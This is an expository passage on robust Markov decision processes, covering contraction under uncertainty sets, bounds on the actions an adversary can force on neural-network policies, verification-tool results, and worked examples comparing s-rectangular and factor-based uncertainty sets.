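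The condition is not needed for a different kind of approximation, in which each state's approximate value is a weighted average of the updated values at some chosen states. This averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions. Since the update contracts that same distance by a factor of $\gamma$, the update and approximation together also contract by $\gamma$ for any uncertainty set. However, this approximation allows less flexibility in the shape of the value function.

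### Average reward

Without discounting, adding a constant $c$ to every entry of a guess adds exactly $c$ to every entry of the update, so the original and shifted guesses stay the same distance apart after the update. The total reward may also be infinite, in which case one usually studies the average reward per step and the differences in value between states rather than the values themselves.

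A natural way to compare two guesses is the span of their difference, its largest entry minus its smallest. The span is a seminorm, which means that it behaves like a norm except that it can be zero for a function that is not zero, here any constant function. Suppose that the next-state distributions from any two states, under any choices by the adversary, share at least a fraction $\omega$ of their probability. For two guesses $u$ and $v$, with rewards that do not depend on the next state, the earlier inequality for two distributions gives

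$$\operatorname{span}(Tu-Tv)\le(1-\omega)\operatorname{span}(u-v).$$

For example, let state $G$ give a reward of 1 and state $B$ a reward of 0. The adversary chooses the probability of staying in $G$ between 0.6 and 0.8, and the probability of moving from $B$ to $G$ between 0.2 and 0.4. It picks the lowest of each, 0.6 and 0.2. Starting from zero, the values grow without limit, but the difference between the two states' values is 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.624 after the first four updates and approaches $5/3$. The increase per update approaches $1/3$, which is the worst-case average reward.

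In this example $\omega=0.4$, so each update multiplies the span by at most 0.6. If the adversary could also choose to stay in $G$ forever or in $B$ forever, the two distributions could have no overlap, and the inequality would give a factor of 1. So over-approximating the adversary's options can remove the guarantee of convergence for average reward, although it never affects convergence with discounting.

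An update that is not a contraction in the span seminorm can still be one in another seminorm. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a recent proof that the robust average-reward operator for a fixed policy contracts under a suitable seminorm. This property is the basis for an analysis of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values from sampled transitions instead of computing each update exactly.

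### Unbounded costs

Discounting alone does not make the update a contraction if costs can grow without limit. Suppose a queue of length $x$ costs $x$ per step, and the adversary can add one customer or none at each step. The worst attack always adds one, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the total discounted cost is $10x+90$. This total is finite for every starting length but grows without bound as $x$ increases, so the largest difference between two estimates of the cost function may be infinite.

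This can be fixed by dividing the difference at each length $x$ by a weight that grows with $x$. With the weight $1+x$, one update can still multiply the distance by up to 1.8, because the weight doubles when the queue goes from 0 to 1. But over $m$ updates, the weight grows by a factor of at most $1+m$, while discounting multiplies the distance by $0.9^m$. The product $0.9^m(1+m)$ first falls below 1 at $m=34$, so 34 updates together form a contraction even though a single one does not. Applying Banach's theorem to blocks of 34 updates then shows that the updates converge to a unique fixed point. With the weight $10+x$, a single update is already a contraction, with factor $0.9\times11/10=0.99$.

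If the adversary could double the queue at every step, each step's discounted cost would be 1.8 times the one before, and the worst-case total would be infinite from any nonempty queue. An over-approximation of its action set that mistakenly allowed this doubling would give an infinite bound on a finite cost.

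## Bounding the attack set of a neural-network policy

In the examples so far, the attack set was a short list of actions. When the policy is a neural network, one has to compute the set from the network's weights, separately for each state. Liang and colleagues point out that this step is unnecessary if the adversary perturbs the action itself, because the set then consists of the actions the perturbation allows. But a false observation affects the action only through the network, and networks are hard to analyse exactly.

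### Why the exact set is hard to compute

A typical policy network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. Each result $z$ then passes through an activation function, most often the ReLU, which returns $\max(0,z)$. A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and its extreme outputs are easy to find. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Few of these patterns occur near any one observation, but finding out which ones do is hard.

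No shortcut is likely to work for every network, because a network can encode 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems made by turning such formulas into networks with one hidden layer.

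A similar construction works for attack sets. Suppose each sensor's true reading is $1/2$ and $\epsilon=1/2$, so the adversary can show any readings $x_i$ from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for true. For the clause above, one ReLU computes

$$\max\big(0,\;1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big),$$

which is 1 if readings of 0 and 1 violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. Two more ReLUs per sensor compute $m_i=\min(x_i,1-x_i)$, the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. With $c$ clauses, let the policy take $a_2$ when the score

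$$\tfrac12-\sum_{\text{clauses}}(\text{clause term})-c\sum_i m_i$$

is positive, and $a_1$ otherwise. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the adversary can show it to the policy, and the score is $1/2$. If none does, the score never exceeds $-1/2$. Rounding every reading to 0 or 1 would change the clause terms by at most $c\sum_i m_i$ in total, so the last term cancels anything the adversary gains from intermediate readings. The adversary can therefore force $a_2$ exactly when the formula has a solution. Even estimating the highest score to within 0.4 would settle the question.

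### Carrying bounds from layer to layer

Instead of the exact outputs, one can compute bounds that are certain to contain them. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. If $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$, the lowest possible value of the sum $b+\sum_i w_ix_i$ is

$$b+\sum_{w_i>0}w_il_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_iu_i,$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the highest. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it turns the bounds $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. Repeating this through all the layers costs about as much as evaluating the network twice.

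Consider a network with two sensor readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Both sums lie in $[-2,2]$, so both hidden units lie in $[0,2]$, and the interval for $y$ is $[0,4]$. The true range is $[0,2]$, because $y=2x_1$ when both units are on, $y$ is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$ when only one is on, and none of these can exceed 2. An output of 4 would require both sums to equal 2, and so $x_1=2$, which is impossible. The interval for $y$ includes 4 because it is computed without accounting for the two units' dependence on the same readings.

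Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. If its input $z$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the range of $z$ does not cross zero, the ReLU is already linear there and needs no approximation. In the example $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so the upper line is $(z+2)/2$ and

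$$y\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

The two occurrences of $x_2$ cancel, which could not happen with intervals. For the lower bound, a slope of $\alpha=0$ on both units gives $y\ge0$, while $\alpha=1$ gives $y\ge2x_1\ge-2$. Both bounds are valid, but the first is tighter, so good tools search for the best slopes.

In a deeper network, the substitution starts at the output and works backwards. We write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, replace each ReLU with a line, and repeat this for each earlier layer until the expression depends only on the observation. For an upper bound on the output, we use the upper line for units with positive weights and the lower line for units with negative weights. Each line depends on $l$ and $u$ for its unit, which we can get from intervals or from the same backward substitution started at that unit.

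The bound of 3 is still too high because the upper line lies above the ReLU. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, both hidden units equal 1, but their upper lines give 1.5. Splitting the problem into cases (branch and bound) removes this error. If $x_1+x_2<0$, then $h_1=0$ and the upper line for $h_2$ gives $y\le2$. If $x_1+x_2\ge0$, then $h_1$ is exactly $x_1+x_2$, but the bound is still 3. Splitting this case again on the sign of $x_1-x_2$ lowers the bound to 2 in both resulting cases. Three cases suffice here, but in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every ReLU.

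| Method | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | $[0,4]$ |
| Linear relaxation | $[0,3]$ |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | $[0,2]$ |

Suppose the policy takes $a_2$ if $y>2.5$ and $a_1$ otherwise. No allowed attack can force $a_2$, but only the last method proves this. With the rewards of the running example, 1 for $a_1$ and 0.5 for $a_2$, the worst-case value is 10, but the first two methods would give 5.

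### What verification tools can handle

A verification tool takes a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. To find an attack set, one can use the tool to check, for each action, whether any allowed observation makes the policy take that action. If the tool finds such an observation, the action belongs to the attack set. If it proves that no such observation exists, the action is not in the attack set. If it runs out of time, the action must stay in the over-approximation but cannot go into the under-approximation. The results therefore give one set that contains the attack set and one that is contained in it, and the computable gap $\hat\Delta$ requires both.

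The 2025 competition ran seven tools on 25 groups of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, an approach that Kaulen and colleagues observe the best tools are converging on. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues from the α,β-CROWN team, still describes formal verification as slow. It adds a step that discards parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample, which cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

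One of the competition's benchmarks, ACAS Xu, is a set of policies. Its 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, take five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and choose one of five turn advisories to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, whereas the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds.

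Other networks in the competition had up to 138 million parameters, but difficulty depends less on size than on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the allowed inputs. It also depends on the architecture. The α,β-CROWN team contributed image-recognition transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but cut them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make them manageable.

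A false proof can invalidate a lower bound on the worst-case value, because it removes an action that the adversary can force. The organisers found 55 wrong or unsupported answers from one tool, SobolBox, and 437 when they allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ in checking counterexamples. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its author describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". Several other tools had between 2 and 20. The organisers also found inputs that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine but not on another. A strict guarantee has to cover rounding errors in both the tool and the deployed policy.

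*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) summarises the 2026 round, which again compared tools for speed and scalability on standard hardware. Sasaki and coauthors report on a separate 2026 competition for closed-loop problems, in which a network controls a system over many steps. Bounding an attack set requires only open-loop verification, which covers one pass through the network, because the Bellman updates account for later steps.

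Even so, full verification is too slow to use during training. Liang and colleagues train one of their simulated robots for 2 million steps. At 100 seconds per observation, verifying every step would take more than six years, and the results would become outdated as the policy changed. They therefore use relaxations that take only a constant factor longer than evaluating the policy.

### Discrete actions

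With discrete actions, the network usually gives each action a score and the policy takes the action with the highest one. Suppose that the score $y_i$ of action $a_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$ for all allowed observations. The standard rule keeps $a_i$ if

$$u_i\ge l_j\quad\text{for every other action }a_j.$$

The rule over-approximates the attack set. If a false observation makes the policy take $a_i$, then at that observation $u_i\ge y_i\ge y_j\ge l_j$ for every $j$, so the rule keeps $a_i$. The resulting set is never empty because it contains the action the policy takes without an attack.

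The pseudocode of Liang and colleagues instead requires $u_i>l_j$ for every action $a_j$, including $a_i$ itself. Read literally, this excludes every action when the bounds are exact ($u_i=l_i$), as at $\epsilon=0$. Comparing $a_i$ only with other actions and allowing equality avoids the problem.

The rule can be loose even when the bounds on each score are exact. Suppose the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are $5+x$ and $4+x$, where the adversary chooses $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. Their ranges are $[4,6]$ and $[3,5]$, which overlap, so the rule keeps both actions. But the policy always takes $a_1$, because its score is higher by 1 for every $x$. The ranges overlap because the highest score of $a_2$, at $x=1$, is above the lowest score of $a_1$, at $x=-1$, but the adversary has to choose a single $x$.

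Bounding the difference between the scores removes the error. Since the last layer is linear, one can subtract the weights for one score from those for the other and treat the result as a new output. Here $x$ drops out and the difference is exactly 1. In general, one removes $a_i$ if some other action provably has a higher score at every allowed observation. With $m$ actions, this requires bounding up to $m(m-1)$ differences instead of $m$ scores.

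Comparing actions in pairs can still keep an action that the policy never takes. Suppose three actions have scores $x$, $-x$ and $-0.1$. The third scores higher than the first when $x<-0.1$ and higher than the second when $x>0.1$, so no pairwise comparison removes it. But the policy never takes it. The first two scores always average 0, so at least one of them is always above $-0.1$. A verifier that considers all the conditions together can find such combinations of scores, or it can split the range of $x$.

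### Continuous actions

When the action is a list of numbers, such as motor torques, bounds on each number describe a box. Suppose an attack can make the policy output $(x,-x)$ for any $x$ between $-1$ and 1. These actions form a line segment from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. The smallest box containing the segment is the square $[-1,1]^2$, which includes $(1,1)$, an action that no attack can produce because its components don't add up to zero.

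Using the box can make the computed value much too low. If the two motors are supposed to balance and the reward for an action $(u_1,u_2)$ is $1-|u_1+u_2|/2$, then no attack lowers the reward, and the worst-case value at $\gamma=0.9$ is 10. With the box as the attack set, the adversary picks $(1,1)$ at every step and the computed value is 0. Tightening the bounds on each motor would not help, because they are already exact.

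As with discrete actions, bounding combinations of outputs remedies this. Bounds on $u_1+u_2$ reduce the square to the segment. Some tools use shapes that preserve such relationships between outputs automatically. For example, a zonotope describes each output as a constant plus multiples of shared variables between $-1$ and $1$, so it can represent $(x,-x)$ exactly. CORA and PyRAT, two tools in the 2025 competition, are based on zonotopes.

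Zonotopes and boxes are convex, but the true attack set may not be. If the policy outputs $(x,|x|)$, the reachable actions form a V, and any convex set that contains the V also contains the point $(0,1)$ between its arms. Branch and bound can cover the V with several smaller sets. With only one continuous action, the reachable actions form an interval, because the allowed observations form a connected set and the network is continuous. Exact bounds then describe the attack set exactly.

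### Randomised policies

An attack on a randomised policy may be unable to force any particular action. Zhang and colleagues' exact update therefore minimises over the action probabilities that false observations can produce. Letting the adversary pick any action that has positive probability is a further over-approximation, in addition to any looseness in the network bounds.

The scores $5+x$ and $4+x$ show the difference. Suppose the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, a rule called softmax. The probability of $a_1$ is then

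$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_1-y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx0.731$$

for every $x$, so the attack changes nothing. If we know only that the scores lie in $[4,6]$ and $[3,5]$, their difference could be anything from $-1$ to 3, and the probability of $a_1$ anything from 0.269 to 0.953. With rewards of 1 and 0.5 and $\gamma=0.9$, the different treatments give the following values.

| What the adversary chooses in the update | Worst-case value |
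|---|---|
| Exact action probabilities at a false observation | 8.66 |
| Probabilities consistent with the separate score bounds | 6.34 |
| Any action with positive probability | 5 |
| Any action that a false observation can make the most likely | 10 |

The last row is the attack set of the deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action. This set is correct for that policy but gives too high a value for the randomised one. Liang and colleagues train with a randomised policy and deploy the deterministic version, so their sets describe the deployed policy.

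For continuous actions, the usual randomised policy adds Gaussian noise to a mean action that the network computes. Every action then has positive probability density, so the set of possible actions does not restrict the adversary at all. If the noise does not depend on the observation, as Zhang and colleagues assume, an attack only moves the mean. For a single action with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, their bound on the total variation distance between the two action distributions comes to

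$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\frac{|\hat\mu-\mu|}{2\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the means without and with the attack. If an attack can move the mean by 0.1 and $\sigma=0.5$, the distance is at most 0.1. By the earlier inequality for two distributions, the average action value then falls by at most a tenth of the difference between the highest and lowest action values. Subtracting this amount in each update gives a valid lower bound without any attack set.

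### Where errors enter in the 2022 method

Liang and colleagues train a network, called a critic, to estimate worst-case action values. For each stored transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, they bound the policy's outputs at $s'$, find the action within those bounds with the lowest critic value, and add the reward to $\gamma$ times that value. They then move the critic's estimate for $(s,a)$ toward this target. The bounds cover the policy's outputs under false observations, but the critic always receives the true state.

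#### The action bounds

For continuous actions, interval bounds in the hidden layers, combined with backward substitution from the output, give a box that bounds the policy's mean action. This box contains the true attack set, so using it in place of that set can lower the worst-case value estimate but not raise it.

According to an implementation note in the appendix, the policy bounds instead come from projected gradient descent, which searches for observations that produce extreme outputs. This search finds only outputs that the network can produce and may miss more extreme ones, so the box would not be guaranteed to contain the attack set, and the estimate could be too high. Two techniques may be swapped in the note, where convex relaxation is used for the penalty on differing responses. The pseudocode uses intervals for the action bounds and a gradient-based search for the penalty.

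According to the same note, both these agents and the standard agents contain an LSTM, a layer that remembers earlier inputs. But elsewhere the appendix describes the standard agents as fully connected, without memory. If the agents did have memory, bounds that cover only the current observation could make the estimate too high, as with the policy that responds to the sum of two readings.

Training also starts with a small $\epsilon$ and increases it slowly. Until $\epsilon$ reaches its final value, the boxes may omit actions that a full-strength attack could force, so the critic learns values that are too high for that attack.

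#### The search for the minimum

For discrete actions, the method checks every action in the set, so the minimum is exact for the current critic. For continuous actions, the 50-step gradient search can overestimate the minimum but not underestimate it. The search takes about 1.68 seconds per batch of 128 transitions and 18% of the total training time.

Liang and colleagues argue that the minimisation is usually easy because the attack set is small. This is reasonable for a small enough box, where a smooth function is nearly linear and gradient descent reaches the minimising corner. But the search covers the over-approximation, which may be much larger than the attack set. If the critic has a local minimum of 4 near the starting point and another of 2 further away, the search can stop at 4. Looser bounds can therefore lower the true minimum over the box and make it harder to find.

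#### The critic

The critic can overestimate or underestimate an action's value because it learns from a limited number of transitions, its targets depend on its own estimates, and the policy it evaluates keeps changing. The box may also contain actions that rarely occur in the stored data, so the data barely constrain the critic's estimates for them.

Taking a minimum over noisy estimates tends to push the targets down. If two actions are both worth 5 and the critic's errors are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the lower estimate is 6 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. This bias makes the estimates more cautious on average, but it gives no guarantee for any particular state.

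| Step | Effect on the estimated worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Box from intervals and linear relaxation | Lowers it |
| Box from a gradient search, if used | Either direction |
| Ignoring the policy's memory, if it has one | Can raise it |
| Smaller $\epsilon$ early in training | Raises it |
| 50-step search, continuous actions only | Raises it |
| Learned critic | Either direction |

To test the critic, Liang and colleagues compare its estimates during training with the reward under the strongest available attack. The two follow the same trend but are on different scales because training normalises rewards, so the comparison can't show whether the estimates are below the true worst case. Even on the same scale, it could only show that an estimate is too high, because an estimate below the attacked reward might still be above the reward under a stronger attack that nobody has found.

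### What a certified version would need

The lower-bound guarantee still holds for the exact fixed point if the action bounds are sound and use the full $\epsilon$, and the policy has no memory. It does not extend to the trained critic. For continuous actions, one could repair the search by applying linear relaxation to the critic, with the action box as input. This would give a proven lower bound on the critic's minimum over the box, so any error in the minimum would lower the target, but the critic's training error would remain.

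One way to deal with that error is to check the critic after training, whatever method produced it. Suppose that each action leads to one definite next state, $s'=f(s,a)$. If the critic $Q$ satisfies

$$Q(s,a)\;\le\;r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(\tilde s)\big)$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every observation $\tilde s$ within $\epsilon$ of $s'$, then $Q\le T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q$. By monotonicity, $Q$ is then a lower bound on the true worst-case action values. If the inequality fails by at most $e$ anywhere, subtracting $e/(1-\gamma)$ from $Q$ restores the guarantee. With $e=0.05$, this costs 0.5 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 5 at $\gamma=0.99$.

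A verifier can do this check without a separate attack set by treating the policy, the transition function and the critic as one network, with the state, the action and the observation error as its inputs. In the example with outputs $(x,-x)$, linear relaxation would carry $x$ through to the critic, which would preserve the dependence between the two motors.

The inequality has to hold throughout the region the process can reach, not just at the stored transitions. Verification tools are already being applied to small problems of this kind. One benchmark in the 2025 competition requires a proof that a safety condition holds everywhere in a bounded state space, with the policy and the system's dynamics built into the network. Its nine control tasks have two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The simulated robots of Liang and colleagues have between 11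 and 111 state variables, and their video-game agents take whole screens as input.

The check also requires a transition function that the tool can bound. If a second network approximates the dynamics, $e$ must also include a bound on that network's error. When the dynamics are known only from recorded data, the result is at best a statistical guarantee, which depends on how well the data cover the states an attack would lead to.

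## Computations on models small enough to solve exactly

When a model has a few states and a known or estimated transition table, repeated updates give the worst-case value to any precision, so differences between computed values come from the uncertainty sets rather than numerical error.

### A machine and a patient

Goyal and Grand-Clément use two models to compare an s-rectangular uncertainty set with a factor-based one, in which each transition row is a mixture of a few shared distributions. The first model has $\gamma=0.8$ and ten states, eight for a machine's wear and two for its repair. The operator can wait or repair. The machine earns 20 per step until it reaches the last stage of wear, where it earns nothing. It earns 18 per step during a normal repair and 10 during a long one. The second model has five health states and a death state, and a doctor chooses a low, medium or high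 dose.

Each study starts from an estimated transition table and an error limit $\tau$. With $S$ states and $m$ actions, the s-rectangular set lets each probability be wrong by up to $\tau$ and limits the absolute errors in each state, summed over all actions, to $\sqrt{Sm}\,\tau$. The factor-based set lets each entry of a factor be wrong by up to $\tau$ and limits the sum of the absolute errors within each factor to $\sqrt S\,\tau$. The machine model has 12 factors, which reproduce the estimated table to within 0.00025. The health model has eight factors, plus a fixed one for death.

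The standard policy maximizes reward under the estimated table, and that reward is scaled to 100. Each robust policy maximizes the worst-case reward over the set in its row of the results.

| Model | Policy | Worst case over | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.07$ | $\tau=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Standard | Factor-based set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| Machine | Robust | Factor-based set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
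| Machine | Standard | s-rectangular set | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| Machine | Robust | s-rectangular set | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 |
| Health | Standard | Factor-based set | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| Health | Robust | Factor-based set | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| Health | Standard | s-rectangular set | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| Health | Robust | s-rectangular set | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |

Comparing values along a row shows how much over-approximation lowers the computed value, because a set with a larger $\tau$ contains the same kind of set with a smaller one. If the true limit is 0.05 and the modeller allows 0.09, the standard policy's computed value with s-rectangular sets is too low by 6.3 points in the machine model and 14.2 in the health model. The health model is probably more sensitive because death is permanent, so a small increase in its probability reduces all expected later rewards.

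The two kinds of set are harder to compare because neither contains the other. Against a deterministic policy, only the row for the chosen action matters in each state. The s-rectangular adversary can use the state's whole error budget on that row, while a mixture of factors can be wrong by at most $\sqrt S\,\tau$ in total. The s-rectangular limit is therefore $\sqrt m$ times as large, which makes it 41% larger in the machine model and 73% larger in the health model. This probably explains much of the difference between the standard policy's two worst-case values. The links between states explain none of it, for the reason given earlier.

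For the standard policy, the factor-based set is less conservative than the s-rectangular set in both models. In the health model, however, the best worst-case value is higher over the s-rectangular set, at 52.09 against 50.26 for $\tau=0.05$. This is probably because the actions in a state share one error budget in the s-rectangular set, so the adversary has to divide it when the policy randomises. In the factor-based set, each factor has its own budget, so randomising doesn't protect the policy in this way.

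The study has no sa-rectangular set, but its results bound how much using one could lower the best worst-case value. The sa-rectangular extension lets the adversary use the state's full budget on every action. A deterministic policy has the same worst-case value over this extension as over the original set, again because only one row per state matters. At $\tau=0.09$ in the machine model, the best value over the extension is therefore at least the standard policy's 85.46, and it is at most 86.62 because enlarging the set cannot raise it. The extension thus lowers the best value by at most 1.2 points here and, by the same argument, at most 7.2 in the health model.

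#### Ordinary performance

A robust policy may earn less than the standard one when the estimated table is correct. Goyal and Grand-Clément measure this difference and also average each policy's reward over 10,000 random tables whose entries differ from the estimates by at most $\tau$. Each cell below gives the results for $\tau=0.05$, 0.07 and 0.09.

| Model | Robust policy for | Reward under the estimated table | Average over random tables |
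|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Factor-based set | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 98.0 / 97.6 |
| Machine | s-rectangular set | 99.3 / 98.5 / 97.8 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 95.8 |
| Health | Factor-based set | 100 / 92.9 / 92.9 | 82.1 / 76.6 / 73.8 |
| Health | s-rectangular set | 91.5 / 91.4 / 89.6 | 74.5 / 70.1 / 64.9 |

The policies for factor-based sets do better in every column, but in the machine model this is because the factor-based robust policy is identical to the standard one.

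In the health model at $\tau=0.09$, the policy for the factor-based set loses 7.1 points under the estimated table and raises the worst case over that set by 0.9. The policy for the s-rectangular set loses 10.4 points and raises the worst case over its own set by 7.2. The s-rectangular policy looks better to someone who takes the worst case seriously, and the factor-based policy to someone who mostly trusts the estimates. Results on the random tables do not show which policy is better, because random errors partly cancel, while an adversary's errors all do harm.

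### Sets estimated from data

Goyal and Grand-Clément choose $\tau$ by hand, so their worst-case values have no probabilistic guarantee. A set built from data can provide one. Suppose the set contains the true transition table with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, every policy's worst-case value over the set is at most its true value. The computed values are therefore lower bounds for all policies at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so one can use the same data to choose the policy. The actual probability can be higher, because the bound may also hold when the set misses the true table, for instance if the true table is better for the policy than every table in the set.

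Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, note that $L_1$ balls are popular partly because they are easy to construct from samples. They cite a 2003 inequality by Tsachy Weissman and coauthors, which has a short proof. Let $p$ be one row of the true table and $\hat p$ the observed frequencies in $n$ independent samples from it. The $L_1$ distance between them is

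$$\|\hat p-p\|_1=2\max_B\big[\hat p(B)-p(B)\big],$$

where $B$ ranges over sets of next states. For one such set, Hoeffding's inequality says that $\hat p(B)$ exceeds $p(B)$ by $\epsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^S-2$ sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the full one, and $Sm$ rows in the table. Adding up the probabilities of failure shows that every row is within $\epsilon$ of its estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

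$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{Sm(2^S-2)}{\delta}}.$$

For ten states and two actions, 95% confidence requires a radius of 0.51 with 100 samples per state-action pair, 0.16 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 10,000. With 1,000 samples, reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 0.1% only increases the radius from 0.16 to 0.18. The number of states matters more, since the radius grows roughly with its square root. With 400 states, two actions and 1,000 samples per pair, the radius for 95% confidence is 0.76, and the largest possible distance between two distributions is 2.

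#### One budget per action or per state

In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026), the authors say that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies than sa-rectangular ones, for example when the sets come from data. This depends on how one sets the budgets. An s-rectangular $L_1$ ball limits the total error over a state's actions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that total gives a radius of

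$$\sqrt{\frac{2m}{n}\log\frac{S\,2^{Sm}}{\delta}},$$

which is 0.28 for ten states, two actions, 1,000 samples per pair and 95% confidence. Against a deterministic policy, the adversary can spend all 0.28 on the chosen action, compared with 0.16 under separate budgets. Against a policy that takes both actions equally often, the average error is at most 0.14, compared with 0.16. At the same confidence, the shared budget therefore gives a tighter bound for the randomised policy and a looser one for the deterministic policy. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that sa-rectangular $L_1$ balls are not a special case of s-rectangular ones, although sa-rectangular sets in general are a special case of s-rectangular sets.

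#### Assurance against average performance

A larger set makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but it can also lead the decision-maker to avoid good actions. In the earlier process, which moves from a starting state to a good or a bad state and back, a risky action reached the good state in 60% of trials, and a safe action is known to reach it 45% of the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, the safe action is worth $0.9\times0.45/0.19\approx2.13$. The modeller subtracts a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality from the risky action's observed frequency, then takes the action with the higher bound.

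| Trials of the risky action | Confidence | Lowest probability in the set | Bound on the risky action's value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.478 | 2.26 | Risky |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.414 | 1.96 | Safe |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.541 | 2.56 | Risky |

If the true probability is 0.6, the risky action is worth 2.84. Requiring 99.9% confidence with only 100 trials then lowers the actual reward by 0.71. A smaller increase in confidence might not have lowered it, since the reward changes only when the set becomes large enough to change the decision. More data removes the conflict between confidence and reward in this example.

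A set can also be so large that all policies have the same worst-case value. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which action $a_1$ reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and action $a_2$ reaches it with probability $2\xi$. The adversary picks $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5, and the worst case is $\xi=0$, where every policy earns nothing. But at $\xi=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, always taking $a_2$ is worth 6.21, while always taking $a_1$ is worth 4.50.

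Software may break such ties arbitrarily. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM, a widely used verification tool, on grids where two actions move the agent in each direction. The agent slips with a fixed probability under one action and with at most that probability under the other. PRISM chose the better action in about 22% of states when it came last in the model's list of actions and in 85% to 90% when it came first. Running value iteration again over the tied policies, with the transition probabilities that favour the agent, fixes this. The second run selected the better action in every state, and the two runs together took at most about twice as long as the first alone.

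### Running times

Most of the extra computation in a robust update goes into finding the adversary's minimum. For $L_1$ sets this is a linear program that a general solver can handle, but the problem has a simpler structure. For a plain $L_1$ ball around one row, the adversary moves probability from the next states with the highest values to the state with the lowest.

In an example from Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper, four next states have values 4, 3, 2 and 1 and estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so the expected value is 2.6. A radius of 0.4 lets the adversary move a probability of 0.2, because each move counts once where probability is removed and once where it is added. Moving all of the best state's probability to the worst state lowers the expected value to 2.0. A radius of 1.0 lowers it to 1.4, and a radius of 1.8 lowers it to 1.0, where it stays. The algorithm traces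 this path as the radius grows from zero, and spends most of its time sorting the values. Within a single update, the expected value falls more slowly as the radius grows.

For an s-rectangular ball, the adversary also has to divide its budget among the actions. The algorithm guesses a value and computes, for each action, the smallest radius that would lower its value to the guess. If these radii add up to more than the budget, the guess was too low; otherwise it was high enough. The algorithm then narrows the range and guesses again.

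Ho and colleagues timed these methods against Gurobi, a commercial solver, on random models and inventory problems. The sa-rectangular times are for one state-action pair, and the s-rectangular times are for one state.

| Set | Sizes tested | Speed-up over Gurobi |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular, plain $L_1$ | 50 to 400 states | About 1,000 times |
| sa-rectangular, weighted $L_1$ | 50 to 400 states | About 100 times |
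| s-rectangular, $L_1$ | 25 to 200 states, with as many actions | Mostly 1,000 to 10,000 times |

As problem size increases, the speedup stays roughly constant for sa-rectangular problems but grows for s-rectangular ones. With 200 states and 200 actions, the method was up to 1,500 times faster on inventory problems and up to 49,000 times faster on random ones. It still took about ten times as long as an ordinary update. These figures are for single updates, and a faster update does not reduce the number of updates needed.

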